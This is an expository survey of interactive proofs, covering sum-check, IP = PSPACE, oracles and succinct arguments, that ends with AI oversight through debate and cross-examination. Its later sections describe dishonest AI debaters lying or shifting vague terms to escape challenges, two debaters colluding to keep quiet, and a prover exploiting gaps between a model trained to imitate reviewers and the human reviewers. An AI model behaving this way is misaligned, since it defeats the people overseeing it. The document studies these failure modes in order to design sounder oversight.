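Lund and colleagues avoid this by merging claims in pairs. Given claims about the permanents of two matrices C and D, the prover sends a polynomial f(x) that is supposed to equal the permanent of C + x(D − C). The verifier checks that f(0) and f(1) match the two claims, picks a random number r, and keeps only the claim that the permanent of C + r(D − C) is f(r). If either original claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeated merging leaves a claim about a single smaller matrix, and the process continues until that matrix has one entry, which the verifier can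 read. The total probability of error is below N³/p for a prime p larger than N!, so for a 10 × 10 matrix it is less than 0.03%.

Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then applied the method to formulas without needing Valiant's theorem. The merging trick became useful again for delegating computation.

### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that IP contains exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory. It was already known that every problem in IP can be solved with polynomial memory. A machine with that much memory can work through all possible conversations one at a time, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the best of the prover's options, to find the highest acceptance probability any prover could achieve.

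For the other direction, Shamir needed an interactive proof for formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ ...". These formulas can express whether a player has a winning strategy in a game of limited length, and every PSPACE problem can be translated into such a formula. To convert a formula into arithmetic, Shamir replaced "there is an x" with a sum over x = 0 and x = 1, and "for every x" with a product over the same two values. The result is zero if the formula is false and positive if it is true.

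The products cause trouble because each can double the degree. Take "for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)". At y = 0 the polynomial is x, and at y = 1 it is x again, so the product is x². After 60 such steps the degree could reach 2⁶⁰, and the prover could not even write down its message. Shamir solved this by renaming variables so that none of them passes through more than two products. Alexander Shen later found another way, which uses the fact that x² and x are equal when x is 0 or 1. After each step, the parties replace f(x) with

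(1 − x)f(0) + x f(1),

which has degree 1 and agrees with f at both points. An extra round of the protocol checks each replacement.

The numbers can also grow to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The prover therefore starts by naming a prime of manageable size that does not divide the final value, and gives a short proof that it is prime. If the formula is false, the value is 0 and no such prime exists.

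The theorem covers any exact probability for a fast procedure, but only if the procedure is fully written out. In the last step, the verifier has to evaluate a polynomial at points like x₁ = 5, which it can't do with an oracle that answers only ordinary questions.

### What the honest prover pays

In sum-check, the verifier does little work, but the prover has to add up a vast number of terms. With 60 variables of degree 1, the obvious method evaluates the polynomial about 2⁶¹ times over the whole protocol, which takes 73 years at a billion evaluations a second. That may be acceptable for a count nobody could otherwise obtain, but it is impractical for a company that wants a server to prove that it ran an hour-long program correctly. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, estimates that naive implementations of the early theory would have taken the prover trillions of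 years even for very short computations.

When the sum is short enough, sum-check is already doubly efficient. Goldreich describes such a protocol for showing that a network contains no group of a given size whose members all know each other. For groups of three among 1,024 people, the sum covers 2³⁰ ordered triples, about a billion, each identified by 30 binary variables. The prover's work is roughly proportional to the number of triples. The verifier takes part in 30 rounds, then does one calculation that takes little longer than reading the list of acquaintances. The polynomial has degree 2 in each variable, so with a prime above 2³⁰ the error probability is below one in ten million.

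In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this to a broad class of computations. They represent the computation as a circuit made of layers of simple gates, each of which combines two values. The number of layers, or depth, measures how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked at once. Adding a million numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes 20 layers, whereas adding them one after another takes almost a million.

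The verifier works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Suppose the output gate adds two values from the layer below, which are really 4 and 9, and the prover claims that the result is 13. The prover sends the line 4 + 5X, which equals 4 at X = 0 and 9 at X = 1. The verifier checks that 4 + 9 = 13 and picks the challenge X = 10, and the prover must then justify the line's value there, 54. That value is −9 times the first gate's value plus 10 times the second's. Each gate's value is a sum or product of two values one layer further down, so the parties can run sum-check on the new claim. In general this leaves claims about two points in the lower layer, which they merge into one by the same line method as for permanents. At the bottom, the only remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier has.

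For a circuit with S gates, depth D and input length n, the prover runs in time polynomial in S, and the verifier runs in time n multiplied by a polynomial in D and log S. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The circuit must have a short description because the verifier doesn't have time to read all of it, and the verifier saves much time only if the circuit is shallow.

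*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) covers a different class of computations, those that run in polynomial time and use little memory, however deep their circuits are. Its protocol needs only a constant number of rounds. Neither result includes the other. Goldreich shows that any problem with a doubly efficient proof must be solvable with memory almost proportional to the input length, since a machine with that much memory could go through all the possible conversations.

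Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, built a model checker that proves its answers interactively. A model checker is a program that tests whether a hardware or software design has a required property. They allowed the prover up to 15 minutes per problem. The verifier never took more than 3.6 seconds, and its error probability stayed below 2.6 in ten million. Proving an answer took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as finding it. The solver was on average almost six times slower than an established tool, because it had to work in a form that suited the proof.

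The sum-check protocol also requires exact arithmetic. Machine learning and scientific computing use rounded numbers, and graphics processors may add them in a different order on each run, so two honest runs can give slightly different results. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues let the verifier accept small mismatches in every round. A prover can then cheat by shrinking a large error a little in each round until it is small enough to pass, whereas in the exact protocol a false claim stays false unless a lucky challenge makes it true. Bitan and colleagues bound the probability of this kind of cheating, but for real numbers the smallest error the verifier can reliably detect grows exponentially with the number of variables times the degree. To compensate, the parties must carry extra digits in proportion to that product. The tolerance is for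 rounding errors in a computation with one correct answer, not for a procedure whose answers vary at random.

### Separated provers and proofs on paper

A verifier can check even more with two provers who cannot communicate. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in January 1990 that the class of problems with such proofs, MIP, equals NEXP. NEXP is the counterpart of NP for witnesses of exponential length, which are too long for a polynomial-time verifier to read. As Babai explains, the verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then picks one at random and asks the second prover the same question. It rejects if the answers differ. A first prover that adapts its answers to earlier questions risks contradicting the second, which has seen only one. If one of 1,000 answers conflicts, the verifier catches it in a single session with probability 1/1,000, and misses it in 10,000 sessions with probability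 about 0.00005. The first prover therefore has to answer as if reading from a fixed table. The verifier uses sum-check to test whether the table encodes a valid witness, and samples random lines through the table to test whether it is close to a polynomial of the right kind.

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is such a table written down as a string. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen places in it, as in the three-bit check described earlier. Soundness now concerns strings instead of strategies. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every string with at least a fixed probability. This holds only if the string is complete before the verifier chooses where to look, because a prover that learned the three positions first could supply three bits that pass. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point out that this is hard to rule out over a network, where the verifier does not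 hold the string and has to ask for each bit.

Argument systems use cryptography to solve this problem. In Joe Kilian's 1992 design, the prover writes a PCP and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of it, computed with a hash function. The verifier then asks for the bits at a few positions, and the prover returns them with evidence that they match the fingerprint. Since the fingerprint is much shorter than the PCP, many strings share it, and a prover with unlimited time could find two of them and switch between them. Soundness is therefore only computational, because it depends on such pairs being hard to find. In return, argument systems can be doubly efficient for every polynomial-time computation, including those that need too much memory for any doubly efficient proof.

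## Why these proofs fail on black boxes, from 1988

Sum-check can verify an exact probability only for a procedure that someone has written out in full. A literature review that uses human readers does not qualify, because nobody can write the readers out as a formula, so to the verifier they are an oracle. Complexity theorists had been adding oracles to computations since 1975 to judge which open problems were out of reach, and that work shows where interactive proofs fail.

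### Oracles as evidence

A theorem relativises if it still holds when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Most proofs in complexity theory relativise because they don't depend on what happens inside each step of a computation. For example, the proof that PSPACE contains NP uses a machine that tries every witness in turn, which still works if checking a witness requires calling an oracle.

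In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay found one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which it does not. A relativising proof of either answer would apply to both oracles and be wrong about one of them, so no such proof can settle the question. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues describe how theorists then found conflicting oracles for many other problems and came to treat such a conflict as a sign that a problem was hopeless. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that no problem with conflicting oracles had been solved, and that people generally took this as evidence that the solutions lay "beyond the current state of mathematics".

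Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that Goldwasser and Sipser first tried to build an oracle relative to which private-coin proofs kept gaining power as the number of messages grew. Their failure led them to prove that public coins suffice.

### An oracle built to defeat every verifier

The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A typical one is deciding whether a formula is false under every setting of its variables. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, built an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof. They conjectured that the same was true without an oracle.

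The standard way to build such an oracle starts from a claim like "the oracle answers no to every 40-bit question". There are 2⁴⁰ of these questions, about 1.1 trillion. Suppose a verifier makes at most 1,000 queries, and some prover convinces it with probability at least 2/3 when every answer is no. Then there must be a question that the verifier asks with probability below one in a billion. The designer of the oracle changes the answer to that question to yes. The claim is now false, but the same prover still succeeds with almost the same probability, so the verifier is unsound. If no prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3 when every answer is no, the designer leaves the answers alone and completeness fails instead. The designer works through a list of all possible verifiers in this way, moving to much longer questions each time so that later changes do not affect earlier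 failures.

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues used sum-check to refute the conjecture in December 1989. They wrote that, as far as they knew, no one had previously proved a statement that was false relative to a published oracle. Hartmanis and colleagues found an older example that had attracted little attention. In 1977 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had proved that a given amount of memory is more powerful than the same amount of time, but the two are equally powerful relative to some oracle.

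### Almost every oracle will do

The 1988 oracle could still look contrived, since it was built to defeat verifiers. Bennett and Gill had suggested in 1981 that a random oracle would be a fairer test. Their random oracle hypothesis was that whatever holds relative to a random oracle with probability one also holds with no oracle. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proved that IP and PSPACE differ relative to a random oracle with probability one. Shamir had already shown that they are equal without an oracle, so the hypothesis was wrong.

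The example is a parity problem, that of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the n-bit questions. A machine with little memory can ask every question, storing only the current one and one bit for odd or even. A verifier doesn't have time to ask them all, and reversing a single answer changes the parity.

Suppose n is 40 and the verifier makes at most a million queries. Then there is some question that the verifier asks with probability at most 1/3 under nearly every oracle. Chang and colleagues pair each odd oracle with an even one that differs only in the answer to that question. If a prover can convince the verifier with probability above 2/3 that the odd oracle is odd, the same strategy will convince it with probability above 1/3 that the even oracle is odd, which is more than soundness allows. The verifier therefore fails on at least one oracle in almost every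 pair, or at least 49.999% of all oracles.

To solve the problem, the verifier has to be right at every length. Chang and colleagues show that, for a suitable series of increasing lengths, its chance of being right at each new length is at most 2/3. The chance that it is right at all of the first 50 is below two in a billion, and in the limit the chance is zero. Since one can list all verifiers one after another, the probability that any of them solves the problem is also zero. A similar argument covers a problem in co-NP.

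A single prover can still prove parity relative to any oracle if the gap between completeness and soundness can be tiny. Suppose the prover claims that the number of yes answers to the 2⁴⁰ questions is odd.

1. The verifier asks whether the running count was odd or even at the halfway point, and the prover replies.
2. The verifier flips a coin to choose one half of the questions, and the two repeat the first step on that half.
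3. After 40 rounds a single question is left. The verifier puts it to the oracle and checks that the answer changes the count as the prover said.

An honest prover always passes. If the claim is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error at every split, so the coin flips lead to a false step with probability at least 2⁻⁴⁰. The verifier makes only one oracle query per run, but it would need about a trillion runs to catch one lie on average. Chang and colleagues extend the method to every PSPACE computation by having the prover describe the machine's whole memory at the halfway point. As with Papadimitriou's games against nature, the proof system covers PSPACE, but the gap between its acceptance probabilities for true and false claims is too small to be usable. A second prover who knew which half contained the error could point to it, and debate protocols build on this.

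### What does a black box answer at 5?

The sum-check protocol avoids this problem because the verifier can evaluate a written formula at points that don't correspond to any sequence of coin flips. In the example modulo 101, M answered yes if "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" was true, and the verifier finished by computing g(5, 7, 10). Suppose M instead sends x₁ and x₂ to an oracle A and answers yes if A's answer and x₃ are both 1. In arithmetic this is A(x₁, x₂)x₃, so the verifier needs A(5, 7). But A only answers the queries 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the bits encode a text for a human to read, for example, 5 and 7 don't encode any text.

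Mathematically, there is a natural way to fill in the missing value. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable agrees with A on the four real questions, and its value at (5, 7) is

24·A(0,0) − 28·A(0,1) − 30·A(1,0) + 35·A(1,1).

If A computes "or", this is −23, which is 78 modulo 101, as before. If only the answer to 11 changes from 1 to 0, it is −58, which is 43 modulo 101. The value depends on the oracle's answer to every possible question. Four queries are enough to compute it here, but 60-bit questions would require 2⁶⁰. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier would then have to check another sum over all the oracle's answers.

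Theorists have disagreed about how to explain this failure. Hartmanis and colleagues attribute it to unequal access, since a PSPACE machine can query an oracle exponentially many times, while each run of a verifier can query it only polynomially many times. They add that without an oracle, each step of a computation depends on only a few nearby symbols, so a short formula can describe the whole computation. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani had proposed that this local checkability was the property that oracles destroy. Fortnow replied that local checkability survives if the checker can query the oracle by pointing to a stretch of the transcript, and argued that the algebra fails instead.

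In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson tested the algebraic explanation by giving the verifier the missing values. They paired each oracle A with an extension Ã, a low-degree polynomial that agrees with A on ordinary questions and also has values at points like (5, 7). The sum-check verifier needs the extension only in the last step, so the rest of the protocol is unchanged. They proved that every problem a PSPACE machine can solve with polynomially long queries to A has an interactive proof whose verifier can query Ã. They say that a result algebrises if it still holds in this sense. MIP = NEXP, the theorem about separated provers, also algebrises.

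An extension can be a lot to ask for. If it has degree at most 1 in each variable, the number of n-bit questions to which A answers yes is

2ⁿ · Ã(1/2, ..., 1/2),

so a single query gives the exact count without any prover. Modulo 101, one half is 51, because 2 × 51 leaves remainder 1. When A computes "or", Ã(51, 51) is 51 + 51 − 2,601 = −2,499, or 26 modulo 101. Multiplying by 4 gives 104, which leaves 3, the correct count. A pool of readers has no counterpart to such a query, since one answer would have to combine the judgements they would give on every possible text.

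### No succinct arguments either

The parity theorem concerns exponentially many questions and provers with unlimited computing power. Someone checking a review with 10,000 human judgements might hope to do better with an argument system, which only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power. Without an oracle, argument systems handle every polynomial-time computation. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that they cannot do the same for computations that query a random oracle. The ROM is the random oracle model, in which cryptographers treat a hash function as a random oracle.

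A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a computation asks a random oracle 10,000 questions and outputs the parity of the answers, and an argument system lets the verifier check the output with only 100 queries. A dishonest prover can proceed as follows:

1. It asks all 10,000 questions, finds that the parity is even, and claims that it is odd.
2. It picks one of the questions at random and runs the honest prover's program, passing on the oracle's true answers except for that one, which it reverses.
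3. It sends the verifier whatever messages the program produces.

The program behaves exactly as it would with an oracle for which the parity really is odd. The verifier can notice a difference only if it asks the chosen question, and 100 queries include a random one out of 10,000 with probability at most 1%. If honest provers always succeed, this one succeeds at least 99% of the time. It needs little more work than an honest prover, so assuming that provers have limited computing power doesn't help. In general, if the computation asks t questions and the verifier asks v of them, then

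s ≥ c − v/t.

With completeness 1, reducing soundness to 1/3 takes at least 6,667 of the 10,000 queries. A verifier that makes all 10,000 does not need a prover. Barbara and colleagues prove that the verifier must make a number of queries proportional to t, even if the argument is as long as the computation or takes many rounds.

Barbara and colleagues' second theorem shows that the prover's messages must grow in proportion to the length of the witness, so in general the prover can do little better than send the witness itself. Suppose a 100-bit string counts as a witness if the oracle answers 0 to each of 100 questions derived from it, but the prover's argument is limited to 50 bits. There are about 2⁵¹ possible arguments. For any fixed coin flips, a verifier that makes a million queries per argument would ask questions about fewer than two in a billion of the possible witnesses, even if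 it went through all the arguments. Its decision would therefore almost never depend on whether a given witness was valid.

These limits do not apply to some other oracles. Cryptographers have built succinct arguments for computations that query an oracle that signs its answers, and for computations that query some low-degree oracles. Low-degree oracles also appear in recent work on single-prover oversight.

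### A rule of thumb for AI safety

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, proposed that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The verifier in AI oversight is often a person. Other parties can ask a person questions, but they cannot write the person out as a circuit or ask for the person's opinion at a point in a finite field.

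The institute called this a heuristic, partly because its proposal did not define exactly when a result is non-relativising. It said an application that broke the rule could be good news, since non-relativising methods are often stronger. It also limited the rule to settings with a human or similarly messy judge, since other methods apply when an exact checker is available. It regarded relativising as necessary but not sufficient, because an oracle for human judgement does not represent the limits of the AI provers' own intuition.

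Part of the rule follows from the theorems. Sum-check's soundness proof gives no guarantee to a verifier that cannot carry out the protocol's last step. The parity argument goes further and rules out any single-prover protocol that saves most of the queries for every computation and every oracle.

Fortnow warns that a result for random oracles shows only that some oracle with that property exists. The 1988 conjecture went wrong by applying a result about oracles to computations that had none. The heuristic has a better basis, since people really are black boxes to the verifier. But a protocol for overseeing AI only has to work with actual human readers, not every conceivable oracle, so applying the heuristic to it requires a judgement about what those readers are like.

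Readers' answers also follow patterns, unlike a random oracle's. In slides on their paper, Barbara and colleagues note that succinct arguments are easy to construct for an oracle whose answers are easy to predict, because the parties can learn the oracle and then use an ordinary argument system. A company could train a model to imitate its reviewers and, because the model is a circuit, prove claims about it. But the guarantee would cover only the model's judgements, so a prover could exploit any question on which the model and the reviewers disagreed.

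Parity is also an extreme case, because changing any single answer changes the result. Few people would trust a literature review whose conclusion flipped whenever one reader changed one judgement. Later work makes single-prover protocols possible again by requiring computations to be robust to such changes.

Whether a protocol relativises is also a poor guide to its usefulness. The halving protocol and the set lower bound protocol from the 1980s both work with every fixed oracle, but the halving protocol catches a lie only once in a trillion runs, while the set lower bound protocol has a gap large enough to use.

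Human readers, however, may answer the same question differently on different days. The impossibility results still apply to protocols meant to work for every stochastic oracle, because a fixed oracle is a stochastic oracle whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. But protocols designed for fixed oracles may not work for stochastic ones. The set lower bound protocol, for example, loses its guarantee.

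## Two provers who contradict each other, from 1997

The halving protocol rarely catches a lie because the verifier picks each half at random. If a second prover who knows where the mistake is chooses the half instead, a single run is enough to catch the lie.

Suppose a program goes through the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 and counts the primes. The correct count is 78,498. Alice, the first prover, claims 78,499, and Bob, the second, says that she is wrong. The verifier cannot afford to run T = 1,000,000 steps, but it can settle the dispute as follows:

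1. Alice states the count after 500,000 steps. She says 41,538, which is true.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake. Alice's figures imply 36,961 primes in the second half, one too many, so he picks that half.
3. They repeat the first two steps on the half that Bob picked, and continue until a single number is left.

This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Say the last number is 997,997, which Alice has counted as a prime. The verifier tests it, finds that it equals 7 × 142,571, and decides for Bob.

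Alice could have put the extra prime in the first half by saying 41,539, but then Bob would have picked the first half. When the total is wrong, at least one half is also wrong. If Alice is honest, all her figures are true, and the last step passes the test whichever halves Bob picks. The number of rounds is log₂ T, rounded up, so a computation a thousand times longer needs only ten more rounds.

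Each step can also query an oracle. No single prover can usefully prove the parity of an oracle's answers to all 2⁴⁰ questions of 40 bits, but two competing provers can settle it in 40 rounds, and the verifier queries the oracle only once.

When provers defend opposite answers, completeness and soundness both become statements about winning strategies:

- **Completeness c.** If the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that makes the verifier accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
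- **Soundness s.** If the claim is false, Bob has a strategy that keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever Alice does.

In the dispute about primes, c = 1 and s = 0. Single-prover soundness holds against every dishonest prover without anyone's help. The soundness here is weaker because it depends on someone playing Bob's winning strategy. If Bob overlooks the mistake, or has agreed with Alice to keep quiet, the verifier accepts 78,499.

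### Games before a referee

Complexity theorists studied such contests long before anyone applied them to AI. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes a machine that branches as it computes. At some branching points it succeeds if at least one branch succeeds, and at others only if every branch does. This is like a game in which two players choose the branches, one trying to reach success and the other trying to prevent it. In polynomial time, such machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) restates this result in terms of games of polynomial length in which both players see every move, as in chess.

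Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, let the referee flip coins and read only part of the debate. A constant number of bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE, just as three bits are enough for a suitably written NP proof. In a sequel, *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, they showed that this remains true when one debater picks every move at random. An Arthur–Merlin game is a debate of this type, with Arthur as the random debater and a referee who reads everything. The proof that Arthur–Merlin games cover PSPACE needs the algebra of sum-check, which fails on black boxes. This algebra is unnecessary when the opponent is skilled rather than random.

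Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games in which each prover talks to the referee privately. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* summarises their 1997 results. If the provers each take one turn, simultaneously, the games decide exactly PSPACE. With polynomially many turns, they decide all of EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. The proof for EXP again uses the algebra of sum-check.

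Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, used competing provers to let a client with a weak computer delegate work. The client sends the same job to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. They called this refereed delegation, and gave a one-round version for shallow circuits that is sound even against servers with unlimited computing power. A later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation*, motivates the approach by noting that the single-server methods then available were inefficient, limited in what they could compute, or needed many rounds.

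The halving method extends to any number of servers. Whenever two of them disagree, the client referees and drops the loser. An honest server never loses, so its answer is the one that remains. If the state of the computation is large, such as a computer's whole memory, the servers can exchange short fingerprints of it, as in Kilian's argument systems, but soundness is then only computational. *Refereed Learning* (2025) used two competing provers, one of them honest, to help a learner judge the quality of black-box models more accurately and with fewer resources than it could alone.

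### Debate decides exactly PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through such contests. In this zero-sum game, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. After training, users can take a model's first answer without running the debate.

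Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument instead of every consideration about both places. The hope is that each debater attacks the other's weakest point, so that one well-argued line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. This depends on the paper's central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

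To see how far debate could reach in principle, they replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. The proof treats a formula with alternating quantifiers as a game. Take the formula "there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x or y) is true and z differs from y", where each variable is 0 or 1. Alice, who wants the formula to be true, chooses x and z, and Bob, who wants it to be false, chooses y. Alice sets x = 1, waits for Bob's y and picks the opposite value for z, so she always wins. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, Bob could copy her z and win.

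In either case the verifier only substitutes three values. With 60 variables, it would still check only one of the 2⁶⁰ settings. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, and otherwise Bob has one. Every PSPACE problem translates into such a formula, so debate can decide all of PSPACE. Like single-prover proofs, it can decide nothing more, because a machine with polynomial memory can play through every possible debate. If the number of moves is fixed instead of growing with the input, debate reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a single move gives NP.

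Unlike the proof that IP = PSPACE, this proof still works with any fixed oracle, because it translates the computation into a formula by repeated halving. A machine whose state fits in 100 bits has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, so if it halts, it does so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The claim that it gets from its starting state to "yes" in that time becomes "there is a midpoint state such that, for each half, ...", and 100 such halvings leave a claim about a single step. If that step consults an oracle, the verifier asks the oracle one ordinary question. Nobody needs the oracle's answer at a point like 5. The argument in the other direction also still works, since a machine that plays through every debate can query the oracle whenever the verifier would. The only condition is that questions to the oracle have polynomial length.

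Irving and colleagues pointed out that the proof can fail when judgements are noisy. If each step involves chance, Alice can choose the outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The proof also requires honest debaters to do a lot of computation. To name the midpoint of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice has to know the machine's state after 2⁹⁹ of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later set out to remove both limitations.

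### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Only the debaters, not the judge, saw the whole image. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, for a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge, a neural network trained on randomly chosen pixels, then picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

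In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers ran the game with each of the nine possible false digits for every image, and counted the image as a win for the honest player only if all nine lies failed. In a version that was easier for the liar, it didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
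| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge was therefore much more accurate when an honest debater chose pixels to reveal than when the pixels were random, even with an opponent trying to mislead it. Most successful lies involved 8s and 9s. A dishonest debater could pass off a 5 as an 8 especially easily, because the rules did not let the honest debater reveal a black pixel where an 8 would have been white.

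The experiment doesn't test whether training produces good debaters, because neither debater was trained. Both chose their moves with a search program that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely, which approximates perfect play in a tiny game. The more durable finding is that commitment mattered a lot. With four pixels, making the liar name its digit first raised the honest side's share of wins by 25.5 percentage points.

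### Cross-examination

Commitment is harder to enforce when people debate in ordinary language. In 2019 Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles before non-expert judges. Dishonest debaters often escaped by using vague terms and settling on a meaning only when challenged.

For example, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first figure, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each list supports her figure for that range, but together they count 5 twice.

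In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy. Bob may question separate copies of Alice that cannot see what he asked the others. He asks one copy whether the first range includes 5, and another whether the second does. If both say yes, the ranges overlap and the figures do not add up to the total. Otherwise, one of the figures is wrong, and he knows which to challenge. Human debaters can only imitate this, for example by sending a teammate out of the room, but anyone running an AI model can start several copies from the same saved state.

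A copy of Alice that sees only its own question cannot adjust its answer to the other questions. Alice's answers, like those of the separated provers of 1990, must therefore form a fixed table with one entry for every possible question. The table can be far too large for the verifier to read or for Alice to write down.

Consider a network of 2⁶⁰ points, described by a short program that says which pairs are linked. Alice claims that one can colour the points with three colours so that linked points always differ. The dispute takes one move:

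1. Bob names two linked points.
2. The verifier asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first point and another copy for the colour of the second.
3. It decides for Alice if the colours differ, and for Bob if they are the same.

If a valid colouring exists, Alice's copies answer from it and always win. If none exists, every table of colours gives some linked pair the same colour, and Bob names that pair. A single Alice who heard both questions could name two different colours. Her copies could answer at random, but then Bob can put the same question to several of them and show the judge the contradiction.

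This colouring problem is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems with witnesses of exponential length, so debate with cross-examination reaches all of NEXP. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a catalogue of AI oversight proposals by complexity class, lists it at NEXP and plain debate at PSPACE. Separated provers also reach NEXP, even if they cooperate to deceive the verifier, but the verifier then needs algebraic techniques that don't work with black-box oracles. Cross-examination works with any fixed oracle because Bob finds the error. It therefore relies even more heavily on Bob, who has to know how Alice's copies would answer and find one bad pair in an enormous network.

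### Will anyone play the honest side?

Refereed delegation assumes an honest server. Irving and colleagues hoped that training AI debaters would produce one. Neither model has to value honesty for its own sake. If Alice lies, Bob earns a reward by exposing her, and if lying reliably loses, training should push both towards the truth. A shared reward for seeming honest would remove this incentive, since the two could then earn it by telling consistent lies.

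The main evidence in favour was that self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. The opponent is always about equally strong, so each improvement on one side forces an improvement on the other. Using one model for both sides also makes it less likely that Alice can lie in ways Bob is too weak to detect.

Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle at the best strategies, and they described how it might fail to. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they never meet any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Cross-examination may make training even less stable. Barnes and Christiano suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither debater would gain by changing only their own, because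 debaters gain from being unpredictable to the opponent's copies while staying consistent with their own copies.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) addressed one obstacle, the huge number of possible moves. A statement of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, and standard algorithms for learning to play a game need time that grows with the number of moves. They found an algorithm whose time grows only with the logarithm of that number, which is about 900 here. The algorithm relies on an oracle that stands for an AI agent, so the guarantee depends on how good the agent is.

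*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes which problems a training method solves when the trained model is optimal. In the replies, one commenter raised a more basic objection, that no physical machine can play optimally in games this hard, so proofs about optimal play cannot establish that a real system is safe. Another replied that such proofs are still worth having, just as one trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably works given unlimited resources.

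Both points seem right, but the objection matters more to anyone relying on a particular verdict. A method that fails even with perfect players is not worth building, and the PSPACE theorem rules that failure out. But a verdict on a false claim is correct only if the opponent finds the flaw in that claim, which a strong average record in other debates does not guarantee. Assuming that an honest opponent will find the flaw is modest when the dispute is about a million steps, because the opponent can recompute them all, but no opponent can recompute 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Barnes and Christiano later described, in *Debate update*, arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

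### How little of a debate the verifier can read

If someone does play the honest side, the verifier needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read to decide correctly, counting bits of both the input and the debate.

Their protocol works on a circuit of simple gates, each with two inputs. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0, and writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the output if Alice's own record shows a 1 there. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, then the value of that gate and of its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates this takes

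log₂ s + 3

bits, or 23 for a circuit of about a million gates and 33 for one of a billion.

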